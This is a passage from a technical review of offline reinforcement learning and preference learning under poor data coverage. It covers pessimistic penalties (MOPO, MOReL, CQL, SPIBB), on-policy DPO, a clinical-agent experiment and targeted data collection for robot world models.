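| 1 | 14% | 65% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 58% | 73% |
| 0.025 | almost 100% | 50% | 75% |

At β = 1, the lucky records do little harm. The success rate is slightly above the best policy's because that policy also has to stay close to the starting model. At β = 0.1, training leaves the model worse than it started. Pessimism solves the problem here. At 95% confidence, Ji and colleagues' formula subtracts about 0.1 from the main response's score and about 7 from the score of a response seen once. Nearly all the output at β = 0.1 is then the main response, and 75% of the output succeeds.

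Liu proves that a method without pessimism can lose at least 9% of the highest possible value in such a problem, even though the data cover the best policy well. The proof requires β to be at most about 1/35 of that value, and smaller for large datasets. Liu leaves open whether pessimism is ever necessary when β is large. In one set of simulations with a strong penalty, two pessimistic versions lost more than the method without pessimism. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) proves strong guarantees without pessimism for two-player games with a KL penalty, under its own assumption about coverage.

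According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), methods without pessimism in earlier work need either data that cover all policies or an amount of data that grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. The dispute is therefore largely about how strong the penalty is and whether it counts in the final score.

### Comparisons from the current policy

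Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes, rather than rely only on stored data, and the gain can be large. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach for *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the on-policy version, the current model writes a batch of response pairs, an annotator compares them, and the model trains on the result before writing the next batch.

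The first batch comes from the starting model, so it contains few of the best responses. If the batch is large enough, the update still brings the policy closer to its target, and the new policy produces more of those responses. This makes the second batch more informative than the first, and the error shrinks by a constant factor in each round.

Kim and colleagues prove that on-policy DPO needs about C × log(1/ε) comparisons in total to bring its parameters within ε of the target, where C is the number of comparisons needed because of poor initial coverage. Any method that uses only pairs from the starting model needs at least about C/ε² in the worst case. For ε = 0.01, these bounds are 4.6C and 10,000C, leaving out constants.

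Both numbers contain C, so collecting new comparisons doesn't remove the initial data requirement. C can grow exponentially with the distance between the starting model and the target, and the proof requires every batch to be large enough to overcome it. The proof also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the annotator is accurate, and that the policy has a simple form based on known features. In experiments on practical alignment tasks, on-policy DPO did better than offline DPO and improved steadily from round to round.

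### When the policy never produces the right response

New comparisons help with a response only if someone or something produces it. A reward model that has no data on a response has different effects from a policy that never writes it, though the two are easy to confuse because both are gaps in coverage.

| | The policy sometimes writes the response | The policy practically never writes it |
|---|---|---|
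| The reward model scores it correctly | Training can make it more or less likely, as appropriate | The correct score has almost no effect |
| The reward model overrates it | Training can spread the mistake | The mistake does little harm unless training makes the response more common |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, November 2026) reports an experiment that isolates the policy's part in the problem. The language model MedGemma-4B handled simulated patients with chest or abdominal pain. It could ask about 18 findings, with a penalty of 0.03 per question, before choosing one of five actions. The simulator knew each patient's true condition and calculated the reward exactly, so there was no reward model error.

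Murphy and Saenz first trained the model to imitate example dialogues, but left out some or all of those with high-risk patients. When they removed all the high-risk dialogues, the model never chose emergency treatment in the dialogues they sampled. When they kept 30%, it chose emergency treatment in 21% of samples.

Murphy and Saenz then tried to repair the second model with *group relative policy optimization*, which samples eight dialogues for each patient and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. An action with a probability of 21% has an 85% chance of appearing at least once in eight samples. At a probability of 1%, the chance is about 8%. At zero, the action never appears, so the method cannot reinforce it. They did not try to repair the model that had seen no high-risk examples.

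One version of the training gave extra reward for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. The other trained the questioning and the final decision separately. The rewards in the table exclude the extra reward. A dialogue counts as near-optimal if its reward is within 0.03 of that of the best possible procedure.

| Model | Average reward, all 200 patients | Average reward, 14 high-risk patients | High-risk patients with a near-optimal dialogue in 12 samples | Questions per patient |
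|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.337 | −0.285 | 14 | 3.0 |
| Extra reward for informative questions | 0.236 | 0.092 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Questions and decision trained separately | 0.292 | 0.040 | 5 | 4.3 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model could find a near-optimal dialogue for every high-risk patient, but its typical dialogue with them went badly. Both kinds of training improved the typical result but made near-optimal dialogues much rarer. Average reward over all patients also fell. The first trained model asked too few questions, 1.4 per high-risk patient. The second asked too many, and the share of low-risk patients with a near-optimal dialogue fell from 92% to 16%. Murphy and Saenz think the training reinforced nearby strategies that were easier to find, such as asking less or asking about everything.

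These results come from one training run per method and only 14 high-risk patients, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But they show that a policy can produce the right behaviour, receive a correct reward for it and then stop producing it.

Something similar happened in a task about refilling prescriptions, where the supervised examples had no deliberate gap. Reinforcement learning on the final reward alone raised the average reward from 0.318 to 0.431 and cut the number of questions from 2.8 to 1.3, but the average reward for the seven high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032.

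## What does caution about unseen actions protect, and what does it cost?

The pessimistic rule from the theory subtracts a margin of error that shrinks as records accumulate. When there are only a few possible actions, a learner can compute that margin by counting records. A robot's commands are continuous and its states rarely repeat, so practical methods need another way to detect sparse data and a setting for how heavily to penalize it.

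### One penalty and two actions

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract the dynamics model's uncertainty from the reward:

penalized reward = predicted reward − λ × u(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error for action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. MOPO then trains a policy on short rollouts generated by the model, using the penalized reward.

Suppose a well-measured action has a predicted reward of 0.60 with an uncertainty of 0.01, and an unseen action has a predicted reward of 0.80 with an uncertainty of 0.20.

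| λ | Score of the measured action | Score of the unseen action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | unseen |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.60 | unseen |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.40 | measured |
| 5 | 0.55 | −0.20 | measured |

The choice switches away from the unseen action when λ is about 1.05. The switch gains 0.30 if that action is really worth 0.30, and loses 0.30 if it is worth 0.90. The records are the same in both cases, so any λ that rejects the action when it is bad also rejects it when it is good.

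A heavy penalty can also rule out good actions that the data do contain. In the example with 1,000 records, the standard errors are 0.016 for A and 0.069 for B. If we use these as the uncertainties and set λ = 2, A scores 0.468 and B scores 0.462, so the learner picks A even though B has the higher average. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert-level performance even when the dataset includes it.

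### How large should the penalty be?

By the reasoning behind the simulation lemma, a model that misplaces a share m of the next-state probability can inflate the value of a step by at most γm/(1 − γ) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If u is never smaller than m, setting λ = γ/(1 − γ) makes every deduction at least as large as the possible inflation, so a policy's penalized value never exceeds its true value, as Yu and colleagues prove for MOPO. A policy with a high penalized value must therefore have a high true value.

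With a discount factor of 0.95, this λ is 19. If the model might misplace 5% of the probability for an action, the penalty on that action is 0.95, almost the maximum reward for a single step. A penalty this strict leaves little room to improve the policy, so developers tune λ. *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) points out that earlier work often tuned such settings by running policies in the real environment, which defeats the purpose of learning offline.

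### Ending the plan at an unknown step

MOReL, the method of Kidambi and colleagues, divides state-action pairs into known and unknown instead of using a graded penalty. A pair is known if the method can guarantee that the model is accurate there. In the model used for planning, every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a fixed penalty at every step.

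Suppose an unseen step gives no reward but leads to a state with a reward of 1 at every later step, while a well-recorded route gives 0.8 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first plan is worth 19 if the model is right, and the second is worth 16. If MOPO deducts 2 for the unseen step, the first plan scores 17 and MOPO chooses it. MOReL treats the unseen step as leading to HALT, so with a reward of −1 per step there, it scores the first plan at −19 and keeps to the recorded route. MOReL's choice yields 3 less than the alternative if the model is right, but MOPO's yields 16 less if the unseen step really leads to a state with no reward. Yu and colleagues suggest that MOPO's softer penalty may help with this kind of plan, where an agent takes a few risky actions and then returns to familiar states.

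MOReL's possible loss depends on how soon the best policy needs an unknown pair. With unlimited data, a perfect planner and rewards between −1 and 1, Kidambi and colleagues bound the regret by

2/(1 − γ) × average of γᵀ

where T is the number of steps before the best policy first takes an unknown pair. At γ = 0.95, the bound is 31 if this happens after 5 steps and 3.1 if it happens after 50. The largest possible regret is 40, so an early gap in the data makes the bound almost useless.

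### Lowering values without measuring uncertainty

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced a method, CQL, that needs neither a dynamics model nor an estimate of its uncertainty. CQL trains the value estimates to minimize

β × (average value of sampled actions − average value of recorded actions) + ½ × average squared update error

The first term lowers the values of sampled actions, which can come from the current policy, and raises the values of recorded actions. The second keeps each recorded action's value close to its reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Levine and colleagues explain that, because of this second term, the first mostly lowers the values of actions missing from the data.

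For a single state, setting the derivative of this loss to zero gives

value = mean reward − β × (density ratio − 1)

If a policy always takes B, its density ratio for B is 20. With β = 0.01, B's value falls from 0.60 to 0.41 and A's rises from 0.50 to 0.51, so the learner switches to A. B wins only if β is below 0.005. The deduction depends on the fraction of the time the behaviour policy chose B, so ten million more records would not reduce it unless β were also lowered. If the policy samples C, the density ratio is infinite and C's value in a table falls without limit.

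This makes CQL sensitive to the quality of the behaviour policy. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data for two simulated robots and found that CQL did worse as the random share grew. Caution may not explain the whole decline, because the mixtures with more random data also had less expert data.

COMBO applies CQL's idea to a learned dynamics model. It lowers the values of state-action pairs that the policy visits in the model and raises those of recorded pairs. It trains its value estimates on both real and simulated steps, so the learner gets some information about states outside the dataset. COMBO had the highest score on 9 of 12 datasets for simulated robots. Yu and colleagues prove that it can be less pessimistic than CQL under certain conditions.

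### Staying near the behaviour policy

Another family of methods restricts the policy and leaves the values alone. These methods maximize

estimated value − α × distance between the new policy and the behaviour policy

The KL penalty in language-model training penalises a policy's distance from the starting model, which takes the place of the behaviour policy. This distance doesn't depend on how many records support an action, so the penalty for moving from action A to action B is the same whether the dataset has 50 records of B or 5 million.

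*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) uses counts instead. Its method, SPIBB, marks every state-action pair that has no more than a set number of records. The new policy must give each marked action the same probability as the behaviour policy. The remaining probability goes to the best of the other actions.

With a threshold of 50 records, SPIBB marks two actions for the very sick patients in the hospital example: the low dose, which has 20 records, and withholding the drug, which has none. It therefore keeps the low dose at 2% and never withholds the drug. If the recorded survival rates match the true ones, the other 98% of patients get the medium dose, and survival rises from 70.7% to 77.9%. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a variant that also drops marked actions whose estimates are worse than the policy's current value.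 It would give everyone the medium dose and raise survival to 78%. Both versions protect patients from going without the drug, which only 45% would survive, but they would never withhold it even if 95% would survive without it.

*More for Less* (2023) gives the number of records per pair that SPIBB's original guarantee requires:

N = 32V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × log(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ)

V is the highest possible value, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ζ is the accepted loss compared with the behaviour policy, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For the diuretic study's 60 states and two actions, with V = 1, γ = 0.9, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the threshold N is about 16 million. The experiments in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* used a threshold of 10 because it seemed the best compromise, but a threshold that low is a rule of thumb and gives almost no guarantee.

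### Is a model uncertain where it is wrong?

MOPO's guarantee requires u to be at least as large as the model's true error everywhere. The stored data can't confirm this for unseen actions. Practical versions estimate u with heuristics based on an *ensemble*, a set of models trained on the same dataset (*Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning*, 2024).

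The heuristics measure different things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual choice as disagreement between the models, which reflects a lack of data. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* reports that the original MOPO work tested only the largest amount of randomness that any of the models predicted. Action A gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 however many records there are, and a penalty on predicted randomness would still apply to it.

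Disagreement can also be a poor guide to error, because models can agree and still be wrong. Suppose A, B and C are again doses of 1, 2 and 3, and an ensemble fits a straight line to different random samples of the records. As the records of A and B increase from 1,000 to 100,000, the standard deviation of the predictions for C falls from about 0.14 to 0.014, but the predictions stay centred on 0.70. At λ = 2, C then scores 0.67 and B scores 0.59, so the planner chooses C. If the truth follows the curve that gives 0.10 for C, the planner loses 0.50 compared with choosing B.

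Networks with a separate input for each action would do better here, because their untrained weights for C start at different random values, so their predictions would probably differ. If all the networks have learned to ignore the action, their predictions will match again. Whether disagreement reveals an error therefore depends on how the models extrapolate.

With a single generative model, there is no disagreement between models to measure. An autoregressive density model, for example, predicts a probability distribution for each variable of the next state, one at a time. The spread of these distributions estimates how much the next state will vary, but for an unseen action that estimate is also an extrapolation. Several sampled videos may all show a robot successfully lifting a cup when its grip would actually fail.

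The evidence for such penalties is mixed. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with a learned world model and reports success on real robots. Removing the penalty for disagreement also lowered the average score of BA-MCTS, the tree-search method tested on simulated robots. But Yu and colleagues found in their work on COMBO that uncertainty estimates were inaccurate, especially when a task required unfamiliar behaviour. A higher score with a penalty also doesn't prove that the penalty finds model errors. In the edge-of-reach experiment, the penalty seemed to help by keeping untrained values low.

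### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Caution can produce good behaviour even when the rewards are wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. The table shows the scores of ATAC, a provably pessimistic algorithm, where 100 is roughly expert level. Each score for a learned policy is an average over 10 training runs.

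| Robot and source of data | Behaviour policy | Imitation | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained agent | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker, partly trained agent | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, many different policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, partly trained and expert agents | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

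Hopper is a one-legged robot that should move forward quickly without falling. On the first dataset, ATAC did better with every wrong reward than with the true one, and far better than imitation. With zero reward, it stayed upright for an average of 999.7 of the 1,000 possible steps, while the behaviour policy lasted 457.

A recording ends when Hopper falls, and Li and colleagues removed the final step of each fall from the data with wrong rewards. Falling therefore leads out of the dataset, where a pessimistic algorithm assigns worst-case values. If the discount factor is 0.99 and the worst recorded reward is −1, an agent that stays within the data forever earns a discounted total of at least −100. ATAC's settings allowed value estimates as low as −200. Staying within the data can therefore have a higher estimated value than falling, even when every recorded reward is negative. Li and colleagues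 call this incentive to stay within the data the *survival instinct*.

The other part is a favourable bias in the data. In the first dataset, a recording's score was almost proportional to its length, so the behaviour that kept Hopper in the data longest was also good behaviour. An imitator copies the steps that lead to a fall along with all the others, while a pessimistic planner predicts the fall and avoids those steps.

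Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximizes whatever reward it receives, among policies that stay within the data over the long term. If all of those policies are nearly optimal, the reward hardly matters. The proof covers MOPO and MOReL, which learn dynamics models, but the experiments did not test any algorithm of that kind.

The same effect appeared on simulated manipulation tasks. On peg insertion, imitation succeeded 58% of the time, ATAC with the true reward 82%, and ATAC with the wrong rewards 83% to 92%. The researchers had marked success as a final state in which the agent could stay forever, while failed attempts ran out of time. They note that without this marking, the data would generally not have been favourably biased.

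Li and colleagues did use the true reward to choose settings for most of the algorithms. For each dataset and type of reward, they tried up to four settings per algorithm, mainly varying how pessimistic it was, and kept the one that performed best on the true reward in a few trial runs. Someone without access to the true reward could not choose settings this way.

### What wrong rewards reveal about benchmarks

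A high score on such a dataset doesn't show that an algorithm made good use of the rewards. Li and colleagues therefore suggest training each algorithm on wrong rewards as well and measuring the dataset's bias by

best possible score / (best possible score − lowest score with a wrong reward)

If the best possible score is 100, the first Hopper dataset has a bias of 100/(100 − 91.5), or about 12. The HalfCheetah dataset in the table has a bias of 1.7. When the lowest score with a wrong reward reaches the best possible score, the bias is infinite and the dataset can't show whether an algorithm learns from rewards.

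The effect fails in HalfCheetah because all its recordings last 1,000 steps, so bad behaviour stays in the data as long as good behaviour does. The true reward also made a large difference on the Hopper dataset collected from many policies, which contains several ways to survive. With more varied data, an agent can learn more from correct rewards, but wrong rewards can also do more harm.

The choice of algorithm also matters, but wrong rewards were probably not the main cause of CQL's low scores on the first Walker dataset. CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and between 1.2 and 14.5 with wrong ones, but it scored only 2.1 with the true reward after the researchers removed the final steps of falls.

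Li and colleagues also tested whether caution keeps agents safe when the data contain only safe states. They deleted every unsafe step from 16 datasets and ran ATAC without a safety rule. By the rounded results, ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 tasks, compared with 7 for the best specialized algorithm on each task. On the four tasks that involved moving in circles, its costs were 2.8 to 6 times the limit.

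Bias in a dataset can also lead an agent to behave in ways its user does not want. If hospital records are longest for patients who fail to recover, an agent that tries to stay within the data might learn to prolong illness. Li and colleagues warn that with this kind of bias, even correct rewards may not lead to the right behaviour. Staying within the data can also preserve its social biases, and relabelling the rewards does not easily remove them.

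### Labelling missing rewards as zero

Deliberately wrong rewards can be useful. In their work on unlabelled data, Yu and colleagues gave every entry without a reward the lowest possible reward, which they set to zero. If a quarter of the entries for every state-action pair have labels, the average reward of each pair falls to a quarter of its true value, and the ranking of policies stays the same. The ranking can change if one pair has labels on all its entries and another has none.

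Zero labels also err in a safe direction, because they never overstate a reward. A learned reward model can overrate some pairs, and training will then steer the policy toward them. The table compares the two approaches on simulated tasks, with CQL as the underlying algorithm and only 10,000 labeled entries.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Learned reward model | Zero labels | True rewards |
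|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, expert | medium-sized maze | 17.2 | 0.0 | 82.7 | 83.1 |
| Hopper, expert | random actions | 77.1 | 67.6 | 78.6 | 86.1 |
| Hopper, expert | partly trained agent | 77.1 | 51.7 | 64.4 | 64.6 |

In the last row, adding the unlabelled data hurt performance even with true rewards, so the zero labels can't be the main problem there. They did cause harm in another test, which added a million random entries to labelled data from a partly trained agent. Labelling those entries with zero reward lowered the score from 28.7 to 9.9, whereas using their true rewards gave 38.9. Keeping only the unlabelled entries with high conservative value estimates raised the score to 33.2.

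When the unlabelled data instead came from an expert, labelling it with zero reward raised the score from 28.7 to 106.7. Good behaviour was so common in the data that CQL could learn it despite a million wrong labels, much as ATAC did with Hopper. But on a simulated door-closing task, using a reward model led to a 99% success rate, compared with 12% for zero-reward labels.

### Values, policies and unfamiliar states

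By 2024, much research on offline learning aimed to improve value estimates. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tested whether these estimates were what limited agents' performance. They trained values and policies separately on different amounts of data, in 15,488 runs across eight environments.

How an agent turned values into a policy often mattered more than how it learned the values. One common method, AWR, imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high estimated values. Another, DDPG+BC, adjusts the policy directly towards higher values, with a penalty that keeps it near the recorded actions. DDPG+BC did about as well as AWR or better in 15 of 16 settings. On one walking task with varied exploratory data, DDPG+BC scored 191 and AWR scored 99.

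AWR's actions stay within the range of the recorded ones, while DDPG+BC's can move somewhat beyond them. When AWR weights values strongly, it learns mostly from a few highly rated entries and so overfits small datasets. In these tests, DDPG+BC's looser form of caution let the agent make better use of what it had learned, except in a large maze with rare rewards, where the quality of the values mattered more.

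Park and colleagues then let trained agents practise in the real environment on six tasks and compared their actions with an expert's. In many tasks, the agents' accuracy barely changed on recorded states but improved on the states they reached themselves. The agents had apparently learned most of what they could about the recorded states from offline training. An agent penalised for unseen actions still does not learn what to do after a small error takes it to an unfamiliar state.

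Two changes helped with this. When experts' actions contained more random noise, the datasets covered more states, and performance generally improved even though the recorded actions were worse. Small adjustments during use also helped on many tasks. The agent shifted each action in the direction that most increased its estimated value:

new action = policy's action + step size × gradient of the estimated value

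This adjustment relies on value estimates slightly beyond the policy's usual actions, so errors in those estimates can also misdirect it. The value-learning methods in the study avoided unseen actions by training only on recorded ones, and the policies stayed near the data. The results therefore support less restrictive caution, but the study didn't test an agent with no caution at all. MuZero Unplugged succeeded on Atari without an explicit penalty, but its data were unusually varied.

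## What raises the limit: reweighting, more search or new data?

In the example with two possible worlds, action C always gives a reward of 1 in one world and 0 in the other, so a single trial of C would show which world is the real one and remove the unavoidable regret. Action B earns 0.60, so trying C instead earns 0.40 more in the first world and 0.60 less in the second. If both worlds are equally likely, the trial lowers expected reward by 0.10 on that decision, and knowing which world is real then raises it by 0.20 on every later decision.

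Some gaps don't require a new trial. If the stored data contain only a few records of an action, training can give those records more weight. If predictions are noisy, a longer search may help. In their paper on robot world models, Kim and colleagues compared these remedies and combined them into a method called CURE (Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore).

### Three levels of support

The planner in these tests makes one choice per scene, such as the direction of a push, and a world model generates a video of the result. The tasks include kicking a ball towards a goal line in a gust of wind, moving a simulated robot arm, and Language-Table, in which a robot pushes a block across a table towards a target. Language-Table has a simulated version and one based on videos of a real robot. Kim and colleagues scale regret so that the best available action scores 0 and a random action scores 1 on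 average.

In each task, the behaviour policy has a default action, and the researchers varied how often it takes a different one, from 25% of clips at high support to 5% at partial support and 0.5% at low support. In a dataset of 1,000 clips, low support would mean five clips for all the non-default actions combined. With ten possible actions, at least four of the nine non-default ones would never appear, and the rest of those nine would be very rare.

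A separate model scored the outcomes of actions the real robot had not taken, because nobody could run those actions afterwards. The results on real video are therefore only as reliable as that model.

### When can a planner trust its model?

CURE begins with a test that Kim and colleagues call a certificate. It applies the regret bound described earlier to a comparison between the planner and a policy that always takes one fixed action, b:

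certificate for b = average of (predicted value of the planner's choice − predicted value of b) − ε × ‖α_b − α‖

As before, ε is the model's error on the behaviour policy's data, α is the planner's density ratio, and α_b is the density ratio for always taking action b. The first part is the model's predicted gain, and the second is an allowance for model error and sparse data. A model passes if the certificate is above a small negative tolerance for every b.

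In the example with 1,000 records, a planner that always takes B has a predicted gain of 0.10 over A, and the density ratios differ by 4.59. With an error of 0.02, the certificate is 0.10 − 0.02 × 4.59, or about 0.01, so B passes against A. With an error of 0.03, the certificate is about −0.04, so B fails. If C is also an option, the allowance is infinite whether the planner picks B or C, because the test has to compare B with C in both cases.

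A version for single decisions is limited to actions that the data cover reasonably well, so a decision can pass even though an unseen action would have been better.

On simulated Language-Table, the 22% of decisions that passed the certificate had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When the simulated arm pushed a block, decisions that passed had a regret of 0.07, and the others 0.38. Picture quality was a poor guide to regret on Language-Table, where the 22% of decisions whose videos best matched the real frames had a regret of 0.49, and the others 0.26.

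Part of this success comes from distinguishing well-covered datasets from badly covered ones. The rank correlation between certificate and regret was −0.67 over all the Language-Table decisions, but −0.40 among the decisions of any one model. The certificate also rejects many good decisions. Only 37% passed even at high support, where regret was already close to zero.

### Giving rare actions more weight

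Ordinary training fits common actions best because they contribute most of the error. To correct this, one can weight each record by a density ratio, which is the probability of its action under a policy that takes every action equally often, divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. If the behaviour policy takes action A 95% of the time and action B the other 5%, the weights are 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, for A and 0.5/0.05 = 10 for B. Each record of B counts about 19 times as much as a record of A.

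CURE takes its weighting method from an earlier paper on generating counterfactual outcomes, in which Kim and colleagues first fit an ordinary model and then train a second one to minimize

weight × (loss on the recorded outcome − loss on the first model's prediction) + loss on the first model's prediction

This has the same form and the same limit as a doubly robust estimate. For an action that never appears in the data, the second model only learns to reproduce the first model's predictions.

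On simulated Language-Table, reweighting lowered regret from 0.25 to 0.17 at partial support, and further training with more weight on the planner's own choices lowered it to 0.14. At low support, all the models had a regret of 0.72 or 0.73.

Results on the other tasks were mixed. At low support, reweighting lowered regret by 0.23 in the ball-kicking task and by 0.13 on the real Language-Table videos. Low-support data still includes a few clips of other actions, and these were apparently enough for reweighting to help in both tasks. In the task where an arm pushes a block, reweighting raised regret at partial and high support, because large weights on a few records add noise. CURE checks for this on held-out clips and kept the ordinary model in those cases.

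Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, found a similar limit with a world model trained on 200 simulated tasks. Their dataset had far more frames from some tasks than from others, so they trained the model further with equal sampling from every task. On held-out recordings of the same tasks, its predictions improved and depended more on the action. But on ten new tasks, its videos remained much less accurate than repeating the last real frame.

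### Searching longer

A planner can use extra computing time to score more candidate actions, which makes it more likely that a good one is among them. It can also generate several videos of each action and average their scores. Averaging reduces the effect of random variation between videos, but it can't remove an error that all the videos share.

At partial support on simulated Language-Table, raising the number of candidates from 16 to 128 lowered the reweighted model's regret from 0.39 to 0.18 and the ordinary model's from 0.45 to 0.30. At low support, Kim and colleagues found no improvement beyond 16 candidates, and the ordinary model's regret went from 0.75 to 0.77. Averaging 16 videos per action instead of using one lowered the reweighted model's regret from 0.17 to 0.12 at partial support but left it above 0.68 at low support.

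Because this is another case of the optimizer's curse, CURE generates extra videos only for well-supported actions whose scores are too close to the best score to distinguish from it.

### How many records are missing?

When the certificate fails because of thin data, CURE calculates how many clips of each action to collect. With n records, K possible actions and a weight cap of M, the number for an action is

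missing clips = n × (1 / (K × M) − the behaviour policy's probability of the action)

or zero if this is negative. A policy that takes all K actions equally often gives each a probability of 1/K, so the density ratio stays below M only if the behaviour policy's probability is at least 1/(K × M). With 1,000 records, 10 actions and a cap of 10, this minimum is 1%. An unseen action therefore needs 10 clips, an action with 4 records needs 6, and one with 50 needs none.

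The formula sets a share of the dataset, so with 10,000 records it would require 100 clips of the same unseen action. That suits a method based on density ratios, but it doesn't measure how much information about the action is needed. In the two-world example, one trial is enough, while 10 trials of an action that succeeds half the time would leave a standard error of 0.16 in the estimated success rate.

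With 300 new clips chosen by this rule, regret at low support on simulated Language-Table fell from 0.73 to 0.29. Kim and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing 300 clips:

| How the new clips were chosen | Regret afterwards |
|---|---|
| Where support is missing (CURE) | 0.30 |
| All actions equally often | 0.31 |
| The action the model ranks best | 0.34 |
| Where the model is most uncertain | 0.38 |
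| More clips from the behaviour policy | 0.38 |
| From a planner that stays near the behaviour policy | 0.41 |

Trying all actions equally often did almost as well as CURE's rule, because at low support nearly every action lacks data. Choosing where to collect new data matters more when some parts of the data are already well covered. When the researchers had to divide a budget among datasets with different levels of support, an even split needed 900 clips to reach a regret of 0.13, while CURE needed 600.

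More clips from the behaviour policy did surprisingly well. If they departed from the default action as rarely as the old clips, 300 of them would add only one or two examples of other actions. Targeted collection had a real advantage in this test, but it was much smaller than the whole fall from 0.73.

Collecting missing clips lowered regret at low support in all the other tasks except the one where the arm moves freely to a point. In that task, which the researchers had included as a case with nothing to fix, the outcome changes smoothly with the action.

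### Looking for errors with the model's own help

Hansen and Wang chose new data using the kind of rule that did poorly in the table. They generated possible action sequences in the world model, looked for signs that its predictions were unreliable, and ran the most doubtful sequence in the real simulator. One sign was that a predicted frame changed when the model decoded it into an image and encoded it again.

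With 50 such recordings for each of the ten new tasks, the average planning score rose from 0.276 to 0.325, on a scale from 0 to 1. Recordings from experts or from people playing freely gave 0.362, while recordings of random actions lowered the score to 0.228. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, and the study did not test a rule based on missing support, so it doesn't contradict CURE's result. It does show that a model's own uncertainty signals can be useful when they track the real error well. On held-out recordings from the training tasks, these signals had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with that error.

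Planning's tendency to find a model's errors can also guide data collection. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes training policies that exploit errors in the world model or reward model, running those policies on real robots and adding the results to the data. The researchers did seven rounds of this with a humanoid robot. Before that, they had looked for badly modelled situations themselves by exploring the world model in a virtual-reality headset.

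### New data or more caution?

The table shows Kim and colleagues' main comparison, averaged over four tasks. The pessimistic rule scores each action by a low estimate from ten world models.

| Method | Low support | Partial support | High support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Reweighting only | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| More videos per action only | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
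| New clips only, at low support | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Best pessimistic rule, with the same new clips | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| CURE | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Reweighting everywhere barely helped on average at partial support, because gains in some tasks offset losses in others. But removing reweighting from CURE raised regret at partial support from 0.18 to 0.24, so most of the value of reweighting came from using it only where it helped.

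CURE's regret was 10% to 25% lower than the best pessimistic rule's. Three pessimistic rules that used only one world model did slightly worse than the ordinary planner with the same clips. That planner is already somewhat cautious because it favours actions the behaviour policy often took, so the comparison is between more and less caution.

These tests also put cautious methods at a disadvantage, because the test scenes called for actions that the behaviour policy rarely took. The behaviour policy's own regret was between 0.96 and 0.99, nearly as bad as choosing at random. SPIBB, which copies the behaviour policy wherever records are few, had a regret of 0.49 even at high support. The same caution would do far less harm in a hospital, where the doctors' usual choice is normally reasonable. Kim and colleagues point out that CURE can be combined with pessimistic rules, since those rules change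 the decision while CURE changes the model and the data.

### Altering successful demonstrations

Xu and colleagues' CureWM, despite its similar name, collects missing outcomes in a different way. It takes a successful robot demonstration and changes it from some point onwards, for example by loosening the grip, letting go early or tilting the wrist. The robot or simulator then runs the altered commands, and the method trains an existing world model on the outcomes. This gives the model nearly matching situations in which one action succeeds and another fails, so it can't fit the data well while ignoring the action.

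Running the commands matters because many altered demonstrations still succeed. On LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks, only 242 of about 810 altered demonstrations failed. Labelling every altered demonstration as a failure made the model undervalue successful actions too.

They then tested the model on 484 failures that were not in its training data. An ordinary model given the same amount of further training predicted success for 80% of them. Four models trained with CureWM did so for 30% to 43%, averaging 38%. But false alarms also increased. The main CureWM model wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful attempts, up from 31%, and for 68% of successful attempts with a tilted wrist, up from 35%.

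An alternative is to run the robot's policy and keep its failures. Xu and colleagues compared 140 such failures with 140 altered demonstrations that failed, keeping the successful examples, the number of failures per task and the length of training the same. With altered demonstrations, the gap between the average value a model predicted for successful actions and for failing ones was 0.124, compared with 0.014 with the policy's own failures.

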